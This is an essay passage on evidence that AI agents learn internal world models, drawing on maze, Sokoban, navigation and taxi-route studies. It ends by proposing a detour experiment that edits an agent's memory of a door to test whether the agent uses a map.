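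*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports features that encode which cells of a maze are connected. Such features are a more direct sign of a map than good choices are, but researchers have to change them to find out whether they matter. Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from such changes can be circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to an altered model must adapt well to change, and an agent that adapts well must already have a causal model. I don't find this a serious objection to the Sokoban result, because the planted routes might have turned out to have no more effect than random patterns.

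In the Sokoban agent, good play, readable plans and the effects of changing those plans all support the same conclusion. In other systems, the evidence conflicts. Wijmans and colleagues' sighted agents navigated well, but no map could be found in their memories. Janny and colleagues' robot had a readable picture of its surroundings but repeatedly failed one roundabout trip. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks gave good directions, but the street map reconstructed from them was incoherent. That result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the networks were good at only one kind of journey, not a wide range of goals.

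An agent can also have learned more than its behaviour shows. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, inferring the model from its choices alone may give a poor result, while probing its internal states gives a better one.

The dispute about language models partly depends on the same distinctions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes disagreement over whether these models have world models, and cites Yann LeCun's view that models which produce text one token at a time lack them in principle. The theorem applies to agents of any design, so if such a system could reach a wide enough range of goals in some environment, it would contain a model of that environment. Much of the disagreement should therefore depend on how wide its range is.

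Researchers could combine these methods in a detour test that blocks a route only in the agent's memory. They would let an agent explore a maze without reward, find the pattern in its memory that records an open door, and change it to record a closed one. They would then add a goal that can be reached by two routes, the shorter of which goes through that door. An agent that uses the pattern as part of a map should take the longer route on its first attempt, even though the door is still open and the agent has never found it closed. As a control, they would make an equally large change to the record of a door on neither route.
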